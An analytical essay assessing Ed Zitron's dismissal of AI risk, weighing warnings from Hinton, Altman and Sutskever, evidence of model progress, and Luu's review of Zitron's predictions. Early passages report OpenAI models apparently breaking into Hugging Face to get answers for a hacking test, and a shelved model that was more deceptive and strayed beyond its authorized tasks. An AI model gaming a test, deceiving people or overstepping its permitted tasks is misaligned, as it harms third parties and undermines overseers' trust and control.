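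But we can talk about a program's plans without pretending that it has a mind. People say that a chess program is planning to trap the queen because this helps them predict its next move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behavior the intentional stance. Talking this way needn't excuse anyone, just as a dog's owner still has to pay when it bites someone, even though the dog has aims of its own.

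Blaming human error also doesn't address the concern of safety researchers, who worry that developers will make mistakes with systems that can do a lot of damage. OpenAI asked its models to solve hacking exercises, not to attack a real company for the answers. If the cause was only bad programming, it was bad enough that software from one of the world's leading AI developers did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The incident was still very far from human extinction. The models were apparently trying to get a better test score, and people discovered the attack and dealt with it.

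The incident doesn't fit the sales claim well. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in when OpenAI gave its account, so OpenAI was explaining a public embarrassment, though a cynic could say the account also advertised how capable the company's models were.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

People warned about runaway AI long before there were AI companies that could use the warnings as advertising. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described machines that design better machines, and said the first of them would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the central figure in rationalism, founded an institute concerned with advanced AI in 2000. In blog posts from 2015, before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to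 humanity's continued existence. In 2016 he said that when his friends got drunk they talked about how the world would end, and that one of their most popular scenarios was an AI that attacks us. He added that he had guns, gold and gas masks, according to Techdirt.

Zitron could fairly answer that the idea is old but companies chose to repeat it when they had something to sell. That would explain why they talk about doom so much, but it wouldn't show that they invented the fear or that Altman doesn't share it.

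Geoffrey Hinton is harder for Zitron to dismiss. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his early work on neural networks, the technology behind LLMs, and left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. When the podcast The Last Invention asked about Hinton, Zitron described him as someone who "occasionally speaks to somebody and goes, I'm scared of a computer". He argued that Hinton's warnings work as marketing because a frightening product seems powerful. This account comes from Things I Know Nothing About's *AI's Loudest Critic Argues with His Soul, Not His Brain*, which is hostile to Zitron and calls the argument a conspiracy theory.

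That criticism is a little unfair. Hinton's warnings could raise AI companies' valuations even if he had no wish to help them, just as a doctor who warns that a drug is very strong may attract people who want one. But if Zitron means only this, he has given no reason to doubt the warnings, since the drug may be as strong as the doctor says. If he means that Hinton is insincere, he needs evidence, because Hinton gave up his job to criticize the industry he had helped to create.

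The host also asked Zitron about private emails from 2017 in which Altman, Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever discussed their fears about AGI. The emails matter because OpenAI had no ChatGPT to promote then, and the three men weren't writing for the public. Zitron dismissed them as "bloviating rich guys" enjoying their own importance. Self-importance would explain the grand language, but by explaining it this way Zitron gives up the idea that they were lying to customers.

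Zitron could have made more use of the emails' contents. In one from September 2017, which Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public, Sutskever worried that whoever controlled AGI might become a dictator, and that Musk could be that person. Sutskever also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation. The emails are therefore good evidence that Sutskever was sincere, but weaker evidence about Altman. Much of the fear in them was of powerful men, which is close to what Zitron tells people to fear.

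### Models that companies held back

Companies' claims about particular models are easier to check than predictions of extinction. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. StationLM's *Anthropic’s Mythos Has Changed Cybersecurity Forever. What Now?* explains that Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software first.

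Skeptics have reason to be suspicious, because few advertisements are better than saying a product is too powerful to sell. OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 over dangers that now look slight. Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use in June 2026, with added safeguards, so it gave up only about two months of wider sales. Anthropic may have welcomed the publicity, but the danger it described was not made up. The companies that own the software can check whether a reported flaw is real. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence that June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

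OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as advertising. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model, planned for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do. Unlike Mythos, which had sounded too capable, GPT-6.1 sounded unreliable, and businesses don't want to buy an assistant that deceives them.

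Zitron could say that OpenAI needed to look careful after the Hugging Face incident, or that "safety" was a flattering way to describe a product that didn't work well enough. Either might be partly true. A model that ignores its instructions is both unsafe and hard to sell, so OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to shelve it. If so, the safety tests were measuring a real problem that customers would also care about.

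### Harms that are already here

Zitron's angriest charge is that Coxon "does not really care about the actual harms of AI". He lists harms Coxon did not mention: a lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role as a "suicide coach", a murder-suicide, mass shootings in Florida and Canada, and gas turbines that power an xAI data center and, Zitron says, poison Black communities. On The Last Invention, he similarly asked why Hinton didn't seem to care about Black people who fall ill because of data centers. The host pointed out that Hinton does talk about nearer-term harms, such as lost jobs and bias.

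These harms deserve attention, but Coxon's silence about them is poor evidence that he doesn't care, because he was explaining why he had quit a job training models and had no special knowledge of gas turbines.

The diversion claim would be more serious if talk of extinction made the public care less about other harms, but Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found no evidence of this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments, a total of 10,800 participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. People also worried much more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe.

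This is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that people have a fixed amount of worry and worry about extinction uses it up. Forlini suggests that the two kinds of worry may even reinforce each other, since people already anxious about jobs and data centers may have been more willing to listen to Coxon.

But the experiments measured what people said after reading headlines, and attention could also be diverted in newsrooms and legislatures, where time is limited. The journalist Taylor Lorenz, whom Forlini quotes, fears that vague alarm will lead to "terrible policy". The week before Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the development of models until a regulator had written new rules. Whether that regulator would also address chatbots that encourage suicide would depend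 on the rules it wrote. But an AI company would be very unlikely to want its marketing to lead to a pause.

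## Doubting AI progress and doubting AI risk

Zitron doubts that current AI is very capable or will become so soon (progress skepticism). He also doubts that AI poses an existential risk (risk skepticism). Many people hold both views, but neither implies the other.

Someone can think today's AI is poor and still fear what comes later. Yudkowsky was warning about superhuman AI in the 2000s, when no program could hold a decent conversation. Someone can also expect enormous progress without fearing it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI will improve almost everything, and in a 2023 essay he called the idea that it will decide to kill us a "category error".

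### From weak models to no danger

Zitron rarely spells out how his two doubts are connected, but his essays suggest an argument like this:

1. LLMs are close to the limit of what they can do.
2. So LLMs can't become AGI.
3. So AI can't threaten humanity.

Even if LLMs are near their limits, the conclusion follows only if AGI could come only from LLMs and nothing short of AGI could do that much damage.

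Jon Bateman challenged the assumption about LLMs in the Bateman and Zitron interview. He suggested that so much money is going into AI that it might pay for a new method even if LLMs are a dead end, much as the space race produced new technology. Zitron answered that Bateman was only saying that "if they put more money into it, something might happen", and that the companies show no sign of working on anything except LLMs. That is a reasonable answer to an investor, who needs a return within a few years, but a weak one to someone worried about extinction, because a better method could arrive in twenty years and be just as dangerous.

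The assumption about damage is doubtful too. A model that could help someone design a pathogen would need to be very good at biology, but not at accounting.

### Why Zitron thinks LLMs have reached their limits

Zitron's main reason for doubting AI progress is hallucination, where a model states something false as though it were true. In an early 2025 newsletter, he calls this an inevitable side effect of LLMs, which he describes as "probability machines" that guess what should come next. He argues that they can only be as reliable as probability allows, which isn't reliable enough for most businesses. In mid-2026, he still called AI "too inconsistent and unreliable" in *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0* (Zitron, 2026).

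He also thinks the companies are running out of ways to improve their models. They had made each generation better mostly by training larger models on more text with more chips. In *Godot Isn't Making it*, Zitron (2024) argues that they were running short of good text and getting less for their money. Bloomberg had just reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were struggling to build more advanced models, and that OpenAI's next model, Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes. Zitron predicted that Orion would "underwhelm". OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and many users did find it a modest improvement.

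His remaining reasons, which also appear in his booster guide, are that LLMs can't learn as people do and that nobody can reproduce human thinking without understanding it. In the early 2025 newsletter, he also imagines a machine that gets extremely good at throwing a bouncy ball down a hallway along an exact path, and asks whether we would call the machine's arm or the ball intelligent.

Perhaps not, but the machine would still throw very accurately. People can also produce something without understanding it. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and the engineers who build LLMs can't explain in detail how their models arrive at an answer.

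Hallucination is a more serious problem, but Zitron overlooks how much checking can help. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, recalls pointing out in 2024 that a model could write fairly decent code if you ran the code, showed the model what went wrong and repeated this until the tests passed. The final program could be good even though each attempt was unreliable. This works best where checking is easy, as with much code and some mathematical proofs. It works less well for a diagnosis or a legal opinion, where Zitron's warning is still useful.

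The shortage of text mattered less than Zitron expected because developers found other ways to improve models. They gave models practice tasks that a computer can score automatically, so the models could learn by trial and error without new human writing. They also let models use more computing power on each answer, as reasoning models do. Zitron came close to admitting this in his August 2025 booster guide in Where's Your Ed At, where he wrote that reasoning models were "the only way" developers had been able to make new models more effective. He was complaining about cost, but if reasoning made new models more effective, LLMs had not reached their limits when he said they had.

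### Had the models stopped improving?

Zitron has said that progress was over, or nearly over, for more than two years:

- In the summer of 2024 he wrote that generative AI "is peaking, if it hasn't already peaked", as quoted by Piper (2026), in *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*.
- In December 2024 he wrote that its products had "effectively been trapped in amber for over a year".
- In November 2025 he told Bateman: "What we're seeing today is pretty much what they're always gonna be like."
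- In January 2026, according to Luu, he said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".
- In mid-2026, in IT Brew's *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, he allowed for "incremental improvements" and said that models "might be better at coding". He still thought they could do basically the same things as a year earlier.

Luu points out that these statements together imply that AI in August 2026 could do no more than AI in December 2023. He concedes that this is a strict way to read someone who talks loosely. The line about amber is also weaker evidence than Luu suggests, because Zitron was talking about products, and a product can stay much the same while the model behind it improves. But Zitron made the stronger claim in the same essay, writing, "The models aren't going to get better."

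The models did get better. Zitron's guide describes the programmer Simon Willison as someone who works with LLMs every day without being a booster. Willison (2026) wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed a line where "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". He dated this to November 2025, the month Zitron told Bateman that the models were not getting better.

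By late 2026 the evidence of AI progress was much stronger. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and scores them by how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent. An increase that large is hard to describe as the same ability with a few improvements, though the model still failed on more than half of the projects.

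Mathematics is an even clearer case, because a computer can check every step of a proof. Rivka Galchen wrote in The New Yorker in November 2026 that AI was solving problems that had "stumped the field for decades". On 4 December, GeekRadar reported, OpenAI published papers in which one of its models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. Proof-checking software confirmed the main result. In his guide, Zitron advises readers to ask what practical use such feats have. That's a sensible question for a customer, but a system can be capable without being a good product.

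Zitron was right that hallucination would not go away. In the autumn of 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often leading models guess at questions they can't answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at 59 percent of them, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed at only 4 percent and declined to answer the rest. So developers can greatly reduce the problem even if they can't eliminate it.

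None of this proves that LLMs will become AGI. They may have a limit that nobody has reached yet. But Zitron was wrong to argue that we could already see the limit in 2024.

### Luu's review of the predictions

Luu began his review after seeing a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's failed predictions. The post came from a forum for people who want AI to advance faster, so he suspected its author might have picked the worst ones. He asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without specifying right or wrong ones, read or skimmed the posts it linked to, and threw out the predictions it had misread. He also left out predictions that were untestable, almost certain to come true, or not yet due.

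He concluded that Zitron was "wrong on roughly everything". His best example is from early 2025, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted 500 million people to use its Gemini chatbot by the end of the year. Zitron called this "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and said he meant Pichai. Zitron relied on outside estimates that Gemini's app had 18 million monthly users and its website 47 million visitors. Willison quotes figures showing that Gemini had more than 650 million monthly users by October, and Luu puts the number at 750 million by the end of the year.

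Willison isn't sure what counts as a Gemini user, since Google also puts Gemini into Gmail and Google Docs. But that makes Zitron's ridicule harder to understand, because he had been complaining that Google was forcing AI on people everywhere, which would have been an easy way to reach the target.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes two more entries from Luu's list. Zitron thought that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also guessed that the AI bubble would pop by the second quarter of 2026.

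These predictions were bad, but they were mostly about business. Luu left out the most relevant one, Zitron's claim that progress toward AGI will never happen, because it is vague and no date could prove it right. So the review doesn't show that Zitron is wrong about AGI, but it does give us a reason not to be impressed by how sure he sounds. Luu argues that someone who says an executive should be fired over a forecast should almost never be wrong about it, and Zitron often is.

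Luu admits most of the review's weaknesses. ChatGPT's list was not a random sample, and he did the scoring alone, after four hours' sleep. He expected to have made mistakes, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that he had probably confused GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.

Luu also defended Zitron against the Reddit post, which had marked him wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. But Luu didn't count the prediction as a success, because a company that loses billions has to do one or the other.

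Luu noticed that Zitron's later predictions tend to have no date. Zitron has said that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", although he wants boosters to give dates. Heer reports that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. That might be a good answer if he had explained what he had learned, but Luu found failed predictions from as late as November 2025.

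### Skeptics who disagree with Zitron

Gary Marcus shares much of Zitron's skepticism about LLMs. He wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind them, was "hitting a wall", and Zitron credits him with noticing early that LLMs were giving diminishing returns. But Marcus also signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He argued that month that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to be dangerous, because a mediocre, unreliable system can do great harm once enough people depend on it. He worries mostly about catastrophes short of extinction, but he is still alarmed by hallucination, which Zitron treats as a reason to dismiss such fears.

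Marcus has also been more willing to make specific predictions. In December 2024 he made a public bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about how many of ten specific tasks AI could do by the end of 2027.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt the risk for reasons that do not depend on LLMs being weak. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They accept that AI may improve quickly, but they expect people and institutions to adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to keep it under control. An AI that proves famous theorems therefore weakens their argument much less than Zitron's. Their argument would be in more trouble if companies quickly began to let AI run important systems without supervision.

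The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are closer to Zitron on both questions. Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, and Zitron calls LLMs "the most powerful parrots in the world". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise a superhuman machine and people who fear one are promoting the same fantasy. They say more than Zitron about workers and discrimination, and less about whether OpenAI can pay its bills.

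*More Everything Forever* (2025), by Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, treats superintelligence and cities on Mars as among the implausible futures that technology billionaires like to imagine. Becker thinks the fear of an AI apocalypse rests on the same poor reasoning as the hope of an AI paradise.

Cal Newport was more careful than Zitron about progress. After GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, he asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this. Events have gone against his suspicion too, but he had only raised a possibility, whereas Zitron told people what the models would always be like.

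The philosopher Émile Torres is Zitron's most awkward ally. Torres was once part of the effective altruism movement and is now among its harshest critics. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have argued that the ideas behind the race to AGI have roots in eugenics. Yet Torres calls the technology extremely dangerous. When Zitron dismisses the fear of AI as a cult's creed, he treats the believers' strangeness as a reason to reject their belief. Torres knows the believers better than Zitron does and dislikes them at least as much, but thinks they are right to fear what they are building.

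### Is Zitron really a skeptic?

Some critics object more to Zitron's methods than to his conclusions. In 2025 Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, called the claim that DeepSeek's cheap model had upended the industry's expectations "the opinion of somebody who does not know what he's talking about". He said the cost of running models had been falling along a predictable curve, and that readers should prefer writers who understand the technology and interview people at AI companies.

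Zitron quotes this in his guide and replies that Newton had confused prices with costs. AI companies charge by the token, a small chunk of text, and the price of a token had fallen for some models. But reasoning models use far more tokens, so a task could cost more than before. Zitron cites an estimate that the cost of running AI applications had risen about tenfold in two years. Piper says that GPT-4's level of ability had become about a thousand times cheaper. Both could be true, because people were paying for better models and giving them longer tasks. Zitron's point matters for his argument about profits, but it doesn't show that the technology had stopped getting more efficient.

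A good example also supports Newton. In late 2024 he wrote that diminishing returns from training "may not matter as much as you would guess", partly because people at Anthropic didn't think progress was ending. Zitron mocked him in *Godot Isn't Making it* for taking the company's word. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it turned out to be right, which shows that biased insiders can still know something outsiders don't.

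Heer argues in *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* that we shouldn't call Zitron a skeptic. He says a skeptic asks questions in good faith and forms a view from the answers, while Zitron fits facts to a story he already believes, which Heer calls "much closer to conspiracy thinking". Heer adds that Zitron presents readers with an "impenetrable wall of text" and even advertises his newsletter by its word count.

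The charge of conspiracy thinking is too strong for much of Zitron's work. He told IT Brew that he tries never to assume there is a big plan, and he often describes executives as making things up as they go along. But Heer has a point about the recent essays. Piper compared Zitron's writing from 2024 and 2026 and found that he had moved from arguing that businesses weren't using AI to suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic were lying about their revenue. In one case he admitted he had no proof. If he treats bad figures as evidence against the companies and good figures as evidence of fraud, no figures could change his mind.

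Zitron tells his critics that there is a "massive double standard". He says skeptics have to defend every detail, while optimists can take something like *AI 2027* seriously and nobody minds. He is partly right. Luu had earlier checked the predictions of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers often say that 86 percent of them came true, and put the figure at 7 percent. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning is no worse than Kurzweil's.

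But Luu has now examined both men in much the same way, so Zitron can hardly complain that Luu singled him out. Zitron has also received some of the leniency shown to the optimists. Heer complains that Vanity Fair asked Zitron only one question about his failed predictions in an interview that also let him make new ones.
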